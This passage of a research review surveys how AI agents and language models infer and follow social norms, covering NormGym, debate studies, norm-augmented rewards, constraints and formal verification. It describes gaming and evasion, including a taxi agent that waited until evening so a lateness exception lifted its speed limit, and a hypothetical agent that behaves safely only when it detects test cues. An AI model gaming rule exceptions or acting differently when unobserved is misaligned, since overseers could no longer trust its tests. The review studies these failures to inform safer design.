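| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 100.0 | 84.8 | 91.7 | 84.8 | 90.7 | 88.7 |
| Best human attempt per norm (25 norms) | 100.0 | 100.0 | 88.0 | 67.0 | 88.0 | 88.0 |

GPT-5.6 Sol's score roughly doubled when it knew the norm, so its main difficulty was finding the norm rather than following it. Claude Opus 5 reached 96% of its goals in the café and failed mostly by breaking norms. Four smaller open models achieved joint success in at most 4% of runs.

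The ranking of the models is less certain. GPT-5.6 Sol was much worse than Claude Opus 5 at queueing norms but better at allocation norms. Each model also had only one learning phase per norm, so chance could explain part of the 11-point gap between them.

The human score of 88% doesn't show that people are much better than the models. Li and colleagues wanted to check that the tasks were solvable, so they reported the best performance on each norm, not the average. Fifty participants each tried two of 25 norms, an average of four attempts per norm. If every attempt either succeeded or failed, and each had a 41% chance of success, at least one of four attempts would succeed 88% of the time. The average participant may therefore have been no better than GPT-5.6 Sol.

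Conventional reinforcement learning did badly. Li and colleagues trained separate neural networks for each norm, for a million steps each. The networks achieved joint success in 8% or 13% of café runs, depending on their design. Without penalties, they reached nearly all their goals but usually broke the norm, while with penalties they spent more than half their steps waiting, which avoids violations but doesn't complete the task.

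### Learning mainly from one's own mistakes

Li and colleagues tracked the models' guesses over time by having GPT-5.6 Sol rate from 1 to 7 how well each guess matched the true norm. Human judges agreed with 70% of a sample of these ratings and disagreed with 14%. The stronger models' guesses improved quickly during the first 50 steps and then largely stalled, even though the models kept breaking norms and being sanctioned.

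Most of the improvement came after a model's own violations. Seeing another agent sanctioned helped less, and seeing others comply hardly helped at all. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol guessed that nobody may move within six squares of someone from another group. It kept this guess from step 40 to step 96, while other agents made 173 such moves without being sanctioned. Every violation in NormGym brings a sanction, so any one of these moves was enough to refute the guess. The model revised it only after being sanctioned for one of its own moves. Most human participants, by contrast, said they had relied on watching others, or equally on watching others and on their own violations.

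The design of the test may explain part of this difference. The model can read in the prompt when it has just been sanctioned, but it has to spot other agents' red crosses in the picture. Its memory covers the last ten steps and up to five earlier steps at which it was sanctioned itself. It has no such record of other agents' violations, so it may lose track of them unless it mentions them in its own notes. A fairer comparison would present and store both kinds of sanction in the same way. But memory can't explain why the model ignored the 173 moves, since about three of them happened at every step.

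Winiarek and colleagues' results suggest that some models can learn a norm from compliance alone. Nobody in their 38 chats receives a sanction. When the prompt asked only for the next message, Gemini 3.1 Pro followed the hidden norm in 37% of the chats and Claude Fable 5 in 47%. When the prompt added that a repeated pattern or norm might be relevant, these figures rose to 84% and 82%. The hint made little difference to GPT-5.5, and Mistral Medium 3.1 did worse with it. The sample is small, and a preview version of Gemini 3.1 Pro judged all the answers, which may have favoured that model.

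NormGym's prompt already includes an instruction to infer the group's norm, so the lack of a hint can't explain models' difficulty there. The task may be harder because the evidence is spread over many pictures, whereas Winiarek and colleagues selected chats with clear demonstrations that a model can read all at once.

The models in NormGym also inferred norms that didn't exist. Claude Opus 5 often ended with a list of four or more rules. Of the rules it listed, 43% were spurious, and another 29% restated the task instructions, such as avoiding collisions. In one case it described the queue correctly but added a compulsory exit route and several areas to keep out of. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's Bayesian newcomer had a similar weakness. Such false norms hardly lower joint success, because an agent that obeys an imaginary prohibition can usually still reach its goals.

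### Training on other norms

Li and colleagues also tried to teach the skill to a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, and compared several kinds of training exercise. They used 33 of the norms for training and the other 17 for testing in the café. They trained and tested each version of the model on norms from a single family.

| Training exercise | Joint success (%) | Goals reached (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 23.5 |
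| Pick the true norm from a list | 3.9 | 33.3 |
| Choose a permitted action | 2.0 | 43.1 |
| Judge whether another agent's move breaks the norm | 0.0 | 23.5 |
| Choose actions and judge moves | 13.7 | 44.1 |

The model became much better at the exercises, even with norms it hadn't trained on. For example, its accuracy at judging moves rose from 53% to 80%. But this hardly helped it learn a norm by taking part in the community. The best success rate was 13.7% (7 of 51 runs), and part of that may be due to the model getting better at reaching its goals. The trained models still barely changed their guesses after watching others. Larger models might benefit more from such training, but Li and colleagues didn't test this.

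### A debate that excludes rule-breakers

In Wynn and colleagues' experiments, a newcomer has to follow a norm to get help from a group. Three language models discuss difficult multiple-choice questions. Over three rounds, each gives an answer with its reasoning, reads what the others wrote and revises its answer. Two are copies of GPT-5 nano that know and follow a norm about how to write messages. The newcomer is Gemma 3 4B, a small open model that doesn't know the norm.

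The newcomer can read the others' reasoning if its latest message complies with the norm. Otherwise, the others reply only "No response." Each run covers 50 questions. The newcomer starts by watching the others, then takes part more and more often.

The 48 norms include using a lightning-bolt emoji, staying under 30 words and ending with "(end)". In NormGym, a red cross marks one move by one agent. Here, a refusal applies to a whole message, and the problem could be its length, its wording or a missing symbol. The newcomer also never sees anyone else refused, because the other two always comply.

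The simplest version of the newcomer had only a record of its last ten debates added to its prompt. It rarely followed the norms, even when the researchers used Claude Sonnet, and its accuracy on the questions stayed below 30%. Wynn and colleagues conclude that memory alone is not enough to learn a norm.

However, the newcomer's instructions told it only to find constructive ways to restart the discussion if the others wouldn't engage, and didn't mention norms. A hint helped some models a lot in Winiarek and colleagues' chats, so this baseline may show that models don't look for a norm unprompted, rather than that they can't find one.

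### Four normative modules

Wynn and colleagues then added a normative module, a separate component that edits the newcomer's draft to fit the norm before the others see it. Each module is a set of prompts for another language model, which was GPT-5 nano, Qwen3 8B or Gemma 4 31B. They compared four designs:

- Direct edit. The module receives transcripts of earlier conversations and edits the draft to match the patterns in them. It never states a rule.
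- Infer and edit. The module first summarises the group's norm in one or two sentences, using conversations between members who follow it. It then edits the draft to comply with this summary.
- Contrastive. The module compares the members' messages with newcomer messages that met with a refusal, and looks for the simplest rule that separates them. As new evidence comes in, it checks the rule for counterexamples and revises it.
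- Theory of mind. The module also compares the two sets of messages, but it keeps a record of what it believes the norm is and what it is still unsure about. For each member, it estimates what that member believes the norm to be and whether the member is trying to teach or enforce it. It then combines all this into a new guess.

All four can greatly improve compliance, but the results vary widely. Direct edit was the most reliable, with an average compliance rate of 61%. Infer and edit reached 63% with Gemma 4 31B but only 12% with GPT-5 nano and 6% with Qwen3 8B. If the module's summary is wrong, every later edit follows the wrong rule.

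Compliance also depended on the type of norm. The newcomer complied 61% of the time when it only had to insert something, such as an emoji, but 17% of the time when it had to use a word an exact number of times. The lower rate may reflect trouble with counting more than trouble with inference, because a model can know that "true" must appear exactly twice and still lose count. Testing a newcomer that already knows the norm, as NormGym does, would separate the two problems.

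Another result is harder to reconcile with the idea that the modules learn rules. With direct edit and Qwen3 8B, the newcomer began its messages with the made-up word "gramblix" 62% of the time when the norm required it. When the required word was "zorbax", it complied only 2% of the time, although the two rules are otherwise identical.

Some failures may be due to the prompts. The contrastive module's prompt forbids special characters when it edits a message, but about a third of the norms require a symbol or an emoji. The theory-of-mind module's prompt instructs it to ignore differences in length, which makes a 30-word limit hard to discover, as Wynn and colleagues acknowledge. These results therefore don't show which design is best in principle.

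### Copying habits along with the norm

A newcomer can comply with a norm by copying everything the others do. To find out whether the modules were doing this, Wynn and colleagues gave individual members habits unrelated to the norm, such as using a star symbol or the word "side". The group didn't refuse anyone who left these out. Copying these habits is over-imitation, which means copying behaviour that neither the task nor any norm requires.

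Modules that followed the norm better also over-imitated more. In many cases, the newcomer copied habits more often than it followed the norm. The contrastive and theory-of-mind modules, whose prompts direct them to how members' messages differ from newcomers', still over-imitated, though somewhat less.

The modules' written rules had the same fault. In one run, where the norm required a lightning bolt, the theory-of-mind module produced a rule that every message must contain a lightning bolt, a star, the word "side" and the made-up word "velmish". In another, where the norm required a star, the contrastive module's rule listed only "velmish".

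The comparison between habits and norms exaggerates the problem somewhat. Wynn and colleagues counted an interaction as over-imitation if the newcomer copied any of the habits, but there was only one norm to follow. If a newcomer followed the norm half the time and independently copied each of three habits half the time, it would copy at least one habit in 87.5% of interactions. The direct-edit prompt also instructs the model to match the patterns in the transcripts, so a model that copies habits is following its instructions.

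The newcomer could have told the norm from the habits by looking for what both members did, since a habit that only one of them has can't be a requirement for everyone. For the same reason, six visitors avoiding a carpet are better evidence of a norm than one visitor avoiding it six times. But the theory-of-mind module receives the members' messages without labels showing who wrote them.

The newcomer could also have experimented. If exactly one of four features is required, two messages are enough to find it. The first message includes two of the features, and the reply shows which pair contains the required one. The second includes one feature from that pair. None of the modules plans such tests, because each is designed only to make the next message acceptable. Wynn and colleagues recommend that future systems check whether the group would still have refused a message if the message had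 lacked a particular feature.

### When copying is expensive

Copying harmless habits can be a sensible precaution for a newcomer that doesn't know which features matter. Preschool children also copy pointless actions, partly because they think the actions are norms, but they copy fewer when copying has a drawback for them.

Wynn and colleagues therefore changed the habits to ones that used many words, such as writing a sonnet before answering or opening with alliterative sentences from A to Z. They limited the newcomer to 200 words and told both it and its module about the limit. If the newcomer copied a sonnet, it might have no room left for its answer or for whatever the norm required.

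Accuracy and norm-following fell sharply for nearly all combinations of module and model. With Gemma 4 31B, previously the best at following norms, both fell by more than half. Wynn and colleagues conclude that the models imitate indiscriminately and can't tell which behaviour the group enforces.

This explanation is plausible, but the main evidence for it is the drop itself. Sonnets and long lists also make transcripts longer and more cluttered, so the modules may have had more trouble spotting a single emoji. A test with equally long habits and no word limit would show how much of the drop occurs because copying uses up the word limit.

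### Why the two studies differ on imitation

Li and colleagues found much less evidence of over-imitation. They took eight norms on which GPT-5.6 Sol had succeeded in every test run and gave all the other agents an extra habit that nobody sanctioned, such as pausing after every move or always leaving by the same door. The model still succeeded in every run for six of the norms, but did worse on the two that forbid using a door. In one of these cases, it took the other agents' pauses as evidence of rules about queueing and right of way, and missed the real norm.

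This result might have been worse with harder norms. GPT-5.6 Sol had an overall joint success rate of 44%, so these eight norms were among the easiest for it, and none came from the coordination family, where it did worst. A distracting habit probably does more harm when the model is unsure of the norm.

The two studies also measure different things. Wynn and colleagues count every copied habit, even a harmless one, whereas NormGym counts an agent as successful if it reaches both goals without a violation. An agent that copied the others' pauses would take longer but could still succeed. Li and colleagues report that GPT-5.6 Sol never mistook the added habit for the norm itself, which is some evidence against wholesale copying. But the many spurious rules in the models' final guesses suggest that these models also read too much into what they saw.

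Differences between the models could also matter. Wynn and colleagues mostly used small models, and small models did badly in NormGym too. But within the debate study, Gemma 4 31B followed norms about twice as often as the other two models but was not more selective. Better norm-following went along with more copying. This trend might reverse with stronger models, but neither study tested this.

The clarity of the sanctions probably matters. A red cross appears next to the violator at the moment of the violation, which immediately rules out most other explanations. After a refusal, many features of the message could still be the cause. To test whether this matters, researchers could run GPT-5.6 Sol in the debate with the usual refusal and then with one that identifies the faulty sentence. If the model copied far fewer habits in the second case, vague sanctions would explain much of the difference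 between the studies.

### What the simulated communities leave out

Neither study tested GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4 Argon, which their developers released or announced in September 2026. The percentages may therefore understate what the best current models can do.

Learning is also easier in both communities than it would be in a real one, because each has a single norm that never changes and that the group enforces every time. If a group sanctioned only one violation in twenty, as Reddit's moderators did in 2016, a newcomer that learned only from being sanctioned would on average have to break the norm 20 times to receive its first sanction.

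The newcomer in NormGym doesn't have to work out what a sanction is, because the prompt explains the red cross. According to *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026), people have to learn from their surroundings which words and actions count as approval or disapproval. Sanctions penalise the offender, but they also signal to bystanders how people in the group behave. A fixed loss of 20 points leaves out much of this. NormGym therefore tests attribution and adjustment much better than the detection of sanctions.

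*SCENE* (2026) describes a broader test, in which language models play the members of a group chat and follow a script for sanctioning a newcomer. The test measures separately whether the newcomer infers the norm, recognises that someone has sanctioned it and changes its behaviour afterwards. Using language models as the members makes the test more realistic, but they sometimes break the norm themselves or fail to deliver the sanction, so the researchers have to check each conversation before using it.

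Li and colleagues' test measures only whether a newcomer complies with a norm. Newcomers in real communities also help to enforce norms, and Li and colleagues expect a new member of staff in a care home to do both. The newcomer in their test also cannot ask anyone about the norm, whereas Savarimuthu and colleagues' much simpler agents did. For a care robot, asking the staff a few questions might prevent many of the violations from which current models seem to learn most.

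## Building inferred norms into an agent's decisions

Suppose the library robot has watched visitors for a morning and gives the carpet rule a probability of 30%. It loses 2 points on each trip if it goes round the carpet. If it crosses, it loses nothing when there is no rule, but the designers count a violation as a loss of 10 points when there is one. The robot must either cross or go round, so it needs a way to choose a route based on the probability.

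### From a probability to a route

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan define a norm-augmented reward for such decisions. If the learner keeps a separate probability for each candidate norm, the reward is

reward = task reward − Σ P(norm) × cost of violating the norm,

where the sum runs over the candidate norms that the action would violate. Crossing the carpet has an expected penalty of 0.3 × 10 = 3 points. This is more than the 2 points for the detour, so the robot goes round, even though it thinks the rule probably doesn't exist.

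The robot should comply whenever the probability that the rule exists exceeds the points lost by the detour divided by the penalty for a violation, which is 2/10, or 20%. The decision depends on the violation penalty as much as on the probability. If the designers had set that penalty at 5 points, the expected penalty would be 1.5 points, less than the 2 lost by the detour, and the robot would cross. The robot can learn little about the size of the penalty from observation. Weights learned from how people resolve conflicts between norms could supply part of it, but otherwise the designers have to guess.

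### Thresholds, samples and questions

In their experiments, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan used two shortcuts to avoid averaging over every possible set of norms. With thresholding, an agent obeys only the norms whose probability is above a fixed level. With sampling, the agent draws a set of norms at random according to their probabilities, obeys that set for a while and then draws again. A robot could also ask somebody. The table compares these options for the carpet, assuming the 30% probability is right.

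| Method | What the robot does | Average cost per trip |
|---|---|---|
| Weigh the expected penalty | Always goes round | 2.0 |
| Obey only norms above 50% | Always crosses | 3.0 |
| Sample | Goes round on 30% of trips | 2.7 |
| Ask someone who knows | Goes round only if there is a rule | 0.6, plus the cost of asking |

The best threshold varies from norm to norm. For the carpet, it is 20%. If leaving a trolley in front of the fire exit loses 1,000 points and parking it elsewhere loses 2, the best threshold is 0.2%. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan suggest that thresholding may be appropriate when violations cause large enough losses, but this is true only if the threshold is low. They used 95%, and a robot with that threshold would leave the trolley in front of the fire exit even if it were 90% sure that a norm forbade it.

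Sampling does worse than always going round, but each crossing is a small experiment that produces information, because the librarian's reaction changes the probability for later trips. Any harm from these experiments falls on the people in the library, so sampling is suitable only for norms whose violation does little harm. It also works poorly for obligations, because a new draw can interrupt a duty.

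Asking saves 1.4 points per trip compared with always going round, so a robot that will make the trip 100 times should ask if the inconvenience to the person counts for no more than 140 points. If the person is right only 80% of the time, the saving falls to 0.64 points per trip, which still justifies a question or two in the first week.

### When false prohibitions add up

The norm-augmented reward adds up the expected penalties for all the candidate norms, including those to which the robot assigns a low probability. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's newcomer starts with 68 candidates at 5% each. If an action would break 20 of them, and each violation carries a 10-point penalty, the expected penalty is already 10 points before the newcomer has watched anyone. Standing still breaks few prohibitions, so it often looks like the safest choice. The networks that Li and colleagues trained with penalties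 similarly spent most of their time waiting.

Overlapping candidates make this worse. Suppose the robot is 90% sure of each of three rules: no stepping on carpets, on red floors or on soft floors. One step onto the soft red carpet then has an expected penalty of 27 points, although the librarian would frown only once.

A high threshold prevents this paralysis at the start, but not once the learner has become confident in false rules. The Bayesian newcomer wrongly inferred a ban on moving while the river is very dirty, but this did little harm because the cleaner never fell behind. If the cleaner had fallen behind and also believed in the ban, he could no longer have walked to the river to clean it.

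Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan call such cases "accidentally fulfilled prohibitions" and say that better learners should recognise them. A learner could do this by counting compliance as evidence only when somebody had an opportunity and a reason to do the forbidden thing. Designers could also keep some useful action, such as calling for help, available whatever the robot has inferred.

### Four forms of specification

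Designers can build a norm into an agent by penalising violations, restricting the plans the agent may consider, adding a separate component that checks or edits its proposed actions, or writing the rule down for a language model to read.

| Form | Exceptions | Conflicts between norms | Errors in the norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty in the reward | Breaks the norm whenever this pays, whether or not people would excuse it | Picks the cheapest combination of violations | A false norm causes detours, and too small a penalty has little effect |
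| Hard constraint on planning | Only those in the constraint | Possibly no permitted plan | A false norm can make the task impossible |
| Separate checker | Only those in the checker, but easy to add | Possibly no permitted action | A false norm blocks good actions until someone corrects it |
| Written rule for a language model | May recognise an unwritten exception, or invent one | The model decides, for reasons that are hard to inspect | People can easily spot and edit a bad rule, but the model may misread a good one |

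Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, argues against using penalties to enforce norms that an agent must not break for the sake of reward. If the task reward has no upper limit, some reward may be large enough to outweigh any fixed penalty. Multiplying the reward by zero after a violation doesn't work either, because violations would become attractive whenever the agent expected to lose points, and a second violation would bring no further penalty.

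A hard constraint rules out such trades. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) takes this approach by looking for the policy that best accomplishes a mission among those that satisfy the norms. It does not address conflicts between norms, so it does not cover cases where every policy breaks at least one.

Alcaraz's thesis avoids that dead end by ranking violations above reward. The agent learns two numbers for each action, the violations it can expect and the reward it can expect. It keeps the actions with the fewest expected violations and then takes the most rewarding of these. In his example, a self-driving taxi has four ways to deal with a waiting customer:

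| Action | Expected reward | Expected violations |
|---|---|---|
| Stop on the road | 100 | 1 |
| Drive to the car park at 70 km/h | 80 | 1 |
| Drive to the car park at 50 km/h | 60 | 0 |
| Drive to the car park at 30 km/h | 40 | 0 |

The taxi drives at 50. If all four actions had broken a norm, it would still have had a best choice.

This ranking works poorly for norms that are only probable. If the library robot counted crossing the carpet as 0.3 expected violations, it would take a detour of any length to avoid the carpet, and it would do the same for a rule with a probability of 1%. Alcaraz also describes a version that keeps every action whose expected violations are within a tolerance margin of the minimum. He introduced it to make the agent more flexible and to allow for imprecise estimates, but it would help here too. With a margin of 0.1, a single rule with a probability below 10%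 would no longer determine the route.

### Exceptions and how agents exploit them

The thesis handles exceptions through arguments that attack one another. In one example, the norm is that nobody may stop on the road. A model of the taxi company supplies the objection that this vehicle is a taxi, which would lift the ban. A model of the police adds the counterargument that a nearby car park has free places, which defeats the objection and restores the ban. The agent receives a violation signal only if it breaks a norm that still applies after these arguments are resolved. After training, the operator can remove these models from the taxi so that it doesn't store the company's private reasons.

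Alcaraz tested the design on a 10-by-10 grid with three norms. After two million training steps, the taxi earned 77 of the 79 points possible without a violation. In another version, time spent without a passenger was not penalised. The taxi learned to earn the maximum reward without breaking any norm by waiting until evening to collect its customer, because a taxi carrying a passenger in the evening counted as late, and lateness lifted the speed limit.

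Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance. It is possible whenever a rule has an exception and the agent can bring about the condition that triggers it. For example, a library robot that is allowed to cross the carpet only when it is late has a reason to set off late. Neither penalties nor hard constraints prevent this, because the agent does not break the rule as written.

The designer supplied the norms and exceptions in the taxi test. The thesis also presents an algorithm that learns exceptions from records of behaviour, but the algorithm must be given the norm first, and the thesis relies on existing mining methods to find it. Alcaraz evaluated the parts of the pipeline separately, so the results don't show how a taxi would behave if the mined norms and exceptions were slightly wrong.

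### Checkers and written rules

A separate checker is the easiest form to add to an existing agent. In one common design, which Alcaraz reviews, a supervisor works out which available actions are legal, and the agent chooses among those. The normative modules that edit a newcomer's messages in Wynn and colleagues' debates are also separate checkers.

A checker that looks only at the next action can't detect a trap. Suppose the robot is allowed to enter a side room whose door locks behind it and whose only other exit opens onto the carpet. The checker approves the step through the door because entering the room breaks no rule. Once inside, the robot can't leave without breaking a rule, and it has never learned which violation would be the least bad. A planner that anticipates violations would have kept the robot outside.

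*Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (2026) applies the idea to whole plans. It describes an agent that resolves contradictions between a user's statements over time about what is permitted, then uses the result to constrain its plans. In tests, the agent learned users' changing privacy norms and respected them when passing on information. The tests used synthetic data and covered only one action, sharing somebody's preferences. The method also follows one person's norms at a time, so it can't yet weigh the views of everyone in a library.

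Written rules need the least engineering. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan suggest that a language model could judge whether behaviour complies with a norm stated in ordinary language, or translate the norm into a formal specification, but they didn't build either. A written rule can also express doubt ("visitors probably avoid the carpet, so ask if you are unsure"), though nothing ensures that the model will treat "probably" as any particular probability. Even when Li and colleagues told GPT-5.6 Sol the correct norm with certainty, it missed a goal or broke the norm in about one run in ten.

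### Checking a mined norm before use

People who live with a norm can often spot errors that the data can't reveal. Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, propose a process in which such people help to write and correct an agent's rules. It has five stages:

1. List what the agent can perceive and do.
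2. Work out rules with ethicists, lawyers, developers, regulators and users.
3. Check the rules for conflicts, redundancy, gaps and excessive strictness.
4. Build the rules into the training data and into guardrails that operate while the agent is running.
5. Verify formally that the agent's design obeys the rules.

If a stage fails and going back to an earlier one doesn't help, the developers cancel the agent, which Calinescu and colleagues regard as a good outcome. The norms in this process come from principles, regulations and discussion, not from mining behaviour. But a mined norm could enter as a draft at the second stage, where the people it concerns could reject it or add the exceptions the miner missed.

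The running example is a care robot for people with mild cognitive and physical impairments. One rule requires it to call emergency support within two minutes of a smoke alarm. Another requires it to call within four minutes of finding someone on the floor, unless the person doesn't agree, in which case it must not call for a few minutes. Both rules sound reasonable, but the third stage reveals two faults:

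- If the person on the floor declines help and the smoke alarm then goes off, one rule requires the call and the other forbids it. Calinescu and colleagues suggest shortening the ban to one minute.
- An unconscious person can't agree to anything, so the robot would never call for the person who needs help most. They therefore limit the ban to people who are responsive, which means the robot must be able to ask "Are you okay?" and recognise an answer.

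Once the shortened ban ends after one minute, nothing in the rule prevents the robot from calling against the person's wishes. The repair can also be lost when the rule is implemented. The paper later describes a guardrail for the rule that blocks the call unless the person agrees or a higher-priority rule applies. This may only be shorthand, but a programmer who followed it would bring back the fault with the unconscious person.

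In the fifth stage, a program searches a model of the robot for any sequence of events that breaks a rule. In the example, the engineers have accidentally let the robot finish fetching ingredients before it deals with a fall, so the program finds a sequence in which the call comes too late. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's agents could make a similar mistake, because they fulfil obligations in the order they arise.

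Software exists for the checks in the third and fifth stages, and an earlier project built a prototype of the robot for cooking and emergencies, but the process as a whole is a proposal. Formal verification applies only to the model and the rules that people supply. It can't establish whether the robot's camera will detect a fall or whether a community has the norm in question, so a robot could pass verification and still follow a norm that the community doesn't have.

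Testing whether the norm is real takes new observations. "Never step on the carpet" and "walk along the windows" may fit every trip to the desk equally well, so more trips to the desk are a poor test. A trip from the entrance to the reading room is much more informative, because the two rules require different routes. *NormAct* (2026) uses a related design to test whether robots' planners follow norms. In each scenario, the planner can achieve an ordinary goal with or without breaking a norm, so completing the task doesn't show that it followed the norm.

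### What behavioural tests can't settle

Suppose the robot has avoided the carpet in 1,000 test runs. It may have learned to stay off the carpet at all times, or only when the librarian is at her desk. If she was there for every test, the results would be the same either way.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, states this limit as a theorem. The theorem assumes that testers observe the agent in only a finite set of situations, that the agent may respond to signs that it is being tested, and that at least two accounts of its norms predict the same behaviour in every tested situation but different behaviour elsewhere. Under these assumptions, tests limited to those situations cannot show which account is true.

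The proof is short because the last assumption nearly implies the conclusion. If two agents behave identically in every test, the tests can't distinguish them, whether or not either agent can recognise a test. Recognising tests matters because it makes such pairs more likely and more dangerous. In one of Santos-Grueiro's illustrations, an agent has to cross a bridge over lava, and every test layout has guardrails. Two agents pass, but one merely depends on the guardrails to find its way, while the other uses them as a sign to take the safe path and takes a risky shortcut when they are missing.

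He also shows that the probability of any action can differ between tests and ordinary use by at most √(2I), where I measures how much the agent's observations reveal about whether it is in a test. If I is 0.005 (in natural units, with tests and ordinary use equally likely), the probabilities can differ by at most 10 percentage points. Testers can therefore make results more trustworthy by removing cues that the robot is being tested, for example by testing it unannounced during normal opening hours. But a situation that never came up in testing is itself a cue, so the limit gives little assurance about behaviour in new situations.

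Santos-Grueiro concludes that stronger claims need evidence from inside the system as well as from behaviour. This supports using explicit constraints and checkers, because an inspector can read the rule and see that it doesn't mention the librarian. With a learned reward or a language model, the inspector can read what the designers intended but not what the system learned.

### Monitoring and revision

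A norm that passed every check may still change after the robot arrives. In *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium*, Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues (2026) set out a research agenda for detecting such changes. They call a system of people and artificial agents balanced when its norms match its members' values, and they want to measure how far the norms have moved from those values. They name norm mining as one source of the norms.

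A single violation may be noise, so the paper proposes looking for patterns of violations, open objections and signs that people find enforcement unfair or burdensome. The measures should also distinguish people who comply because they accept a norm from those who comply because they fear sanctions. In the carpet example, this would mean recording how often visitors cross, whether anyone reacts and how often staff tell the robot to take the short way. The paper also suggests that members could deliberately break a norm in a low-risk way and explain why.

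Once the measures indicate a problem, Ajmeri and colleagues envisage searching for possible changes to the norm, then choosing among them in a fair and transparent way that takes account of members' differing values. They warn that norms become irrelevant if they are revised too slowly, and that people can't coordinate if they change too fast. The paper contains no experiments, and the measures it calls for don't exist yet. It lists how much drift should trigger a revision as an open problem.

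How easily designers can revise a norm depends on its form. A robot that weighs expected penalties adjusts by itself and starts crossing the carpet when the probability of the rule falls below 20%. Somebody has to edit a written rule or a guardrail, but Calinescu and colleagues point out that guardrails can be changed without fully retraining the agent. They say that preserving the formal guarantees through such changes is still an unsolved problem. Alcaraz's taxi lets an operator switch a known norm on or off, and in tests it still complied when a random override reimposed the speed limit. It needs further training to follow a new norm.

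Automatic revision is convenient for the carpet rule but risky for the fire-exit rule, because a few careless or malicious visitors could teach the robot that blocking the exit is acceptable. Alcaraz suggests dividing the norms into those an operator may override and a protected set that nobody can switch off while the agent is running. The same division would work for learning. The robot could update the carpet rule from what it sees each day, while any change to the fire-exit rule would have to go back through review.

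## Whether a community's norms should be the specification

Tests and formal checks can show that the library robot stays off the carpet, but they can't show that it should take its rules from what visitors do. People who favour learning rules this way start from the fact that nobody can write a complete specification in advance.

### Why instructions run out

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield made this argument in 2019 by comparing the specification of an AI system to a contract. An employer can't list what an employee should do in every situation, so every employment contract has gaps. A cleaner's contract may not mention vases, but she knows she mustn't throw them away to save time on dusting. Shared norms fill the gaps, and if the two sides disagree about what the norms require, a court can decide. A cleaning robot with the same contract has only the text, unless it can learn the norms.

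*Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (Stańczak, Meade and colleagues, 2025) applies the comparison to language models. It treats a contract as an action together with the reward the developer assigns to it. A complete contract would define the right reward for every possible prompt and answer, but there are far too many of these to list, and values are hard to turn into numbers. Even a short clause such as "no harmful bias" is incomplete, because what counts as harmful or biased depends on context.

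Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in a research agenda published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, point out that a system may not only neglect whatever its objective omits but also take resources away from it. For example, a library robot rewarded only for delivering books has an incentive to occupy the lift that wheelchair users need.

Norms have gaps too, because a general rule doesn't settle how it applies to particular cases. Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell therefore expect that any attempt to write a fixed set of norms into AI systems will almost surely fail. They want AI agents to have normative competence instead, so that an agent can judge how the community would regard an action when it is about to act. In the talk *Alignment is social* (2025), Hadfield gives the example of a designer asked to draw German soldiers from 1943. An image model with a rule against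 drawing only white men may produce something absurd. A human designer would know what was appropriate or ask whether the client was a historian or staging a musical.

On this view, a list of mined norms is not enough. The agent has to keep mining.

### How norms differ from values

Norms mostly prohibit actions, whereas values give people goals, though some norms do require action, such as the duty to help an injured person. Norms also leave most choices open. The carpet rule permits many routes through the library without ranking them, whereas a reward function would rank them. Finally, norms belong to groups. A driver who values safety has no reason of her own to prefer the left side of the road to the right, but she needs to know which side everyone else uses.

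Researchers can study these differences separately, as in constraint inference, which can learn prohibitions from a single demonstrator. But the differences are connected. Prohibitions leave choices open because they rule out only some options, and many prohibitions make sense only because other people follow them.

Some alignment researchers see these features as a reason to aim for norms first. They argue that ordinary AI research will continue to teach systems what to do, and that catastrophes will come from systems that don't know what not to do. If AI systems respected basic prohibitions, people would stay in charge and have time to work out what they value. People also seem to learn their society's norms quite reliably, but they struggle to say what their values are. The argument is that following norms is easier than learning human values in full. It doesn't show that following norms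 is easier than other approaches to safety, such as building systems that accept correction.

A capable system given a fixed list of prohibitions might search for the nearest harmful strategy that the list doesn't forbid. Norms that keep developing could close such loopholes, provided they develop as fast as the system's opportunities do.

### Shared rules without shared values

Norms also let people with different values live together. Contractualism is a family of ethical theories based on principles that people could justify to one another. Under a contractualist approach to alignment, people would decide which roles AI systems should play and which norms go with each. A personal assistant might have to protect its user's privacy, while a system that runs an energy grid would have to treat all citizens fairly. People could agree on these rules for different reasons, and nobody would have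 to add up everyone's preferences.

In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing … quilt* (2025), Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues reject what they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence, the idea that rational people would eventually agree on one ethics if they had enough time and information and were free from bias. They find this assumption in coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal to align AI with what humanity would want if it knew more and thought faster. In their view, societies hold together through practical ways of handling disagreement, such as courts, negotiation and habits of compromise. They recommend that AI systems fit their context and keep adapting, that communities be able to customise them, and that no single authority govern them all.

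Their evidence is that real disagreements often persist even when people get more education, information and time to think. This evidence can't refute the axiom, because nobody has observed people under ideal conditions. But developers won't have ideal conditions either, so they need a way to handle disagreement whether or not the axiom is true.

### Behaviour without a reward function

*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* offers a psychological basis for this approach. In this theory, people act by completing patterns, much as a language model continues a text. They implicitly ask what a person like them does in a situation like this one, and answer from their memories and culture. Most methods for inferring norms instead model people as maximising a reward, which norms restrict or alter.

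The theory defines norms in terms of precedent. An actor is sensitive to convention if changing the precedents in her memory would change what she does. For example, a visitor would be more likely to cross the carpet if all her memories of people walking round it were replaced with memories of people crossing it. Sanctioning can be conventional in the same way. A behaviour is normative when a conventional pattern of sanctioning encourages it, or discourages the alternative, among a large group of people who are mostly strangers, so one family's way of celebrating birthdays isn't normative.

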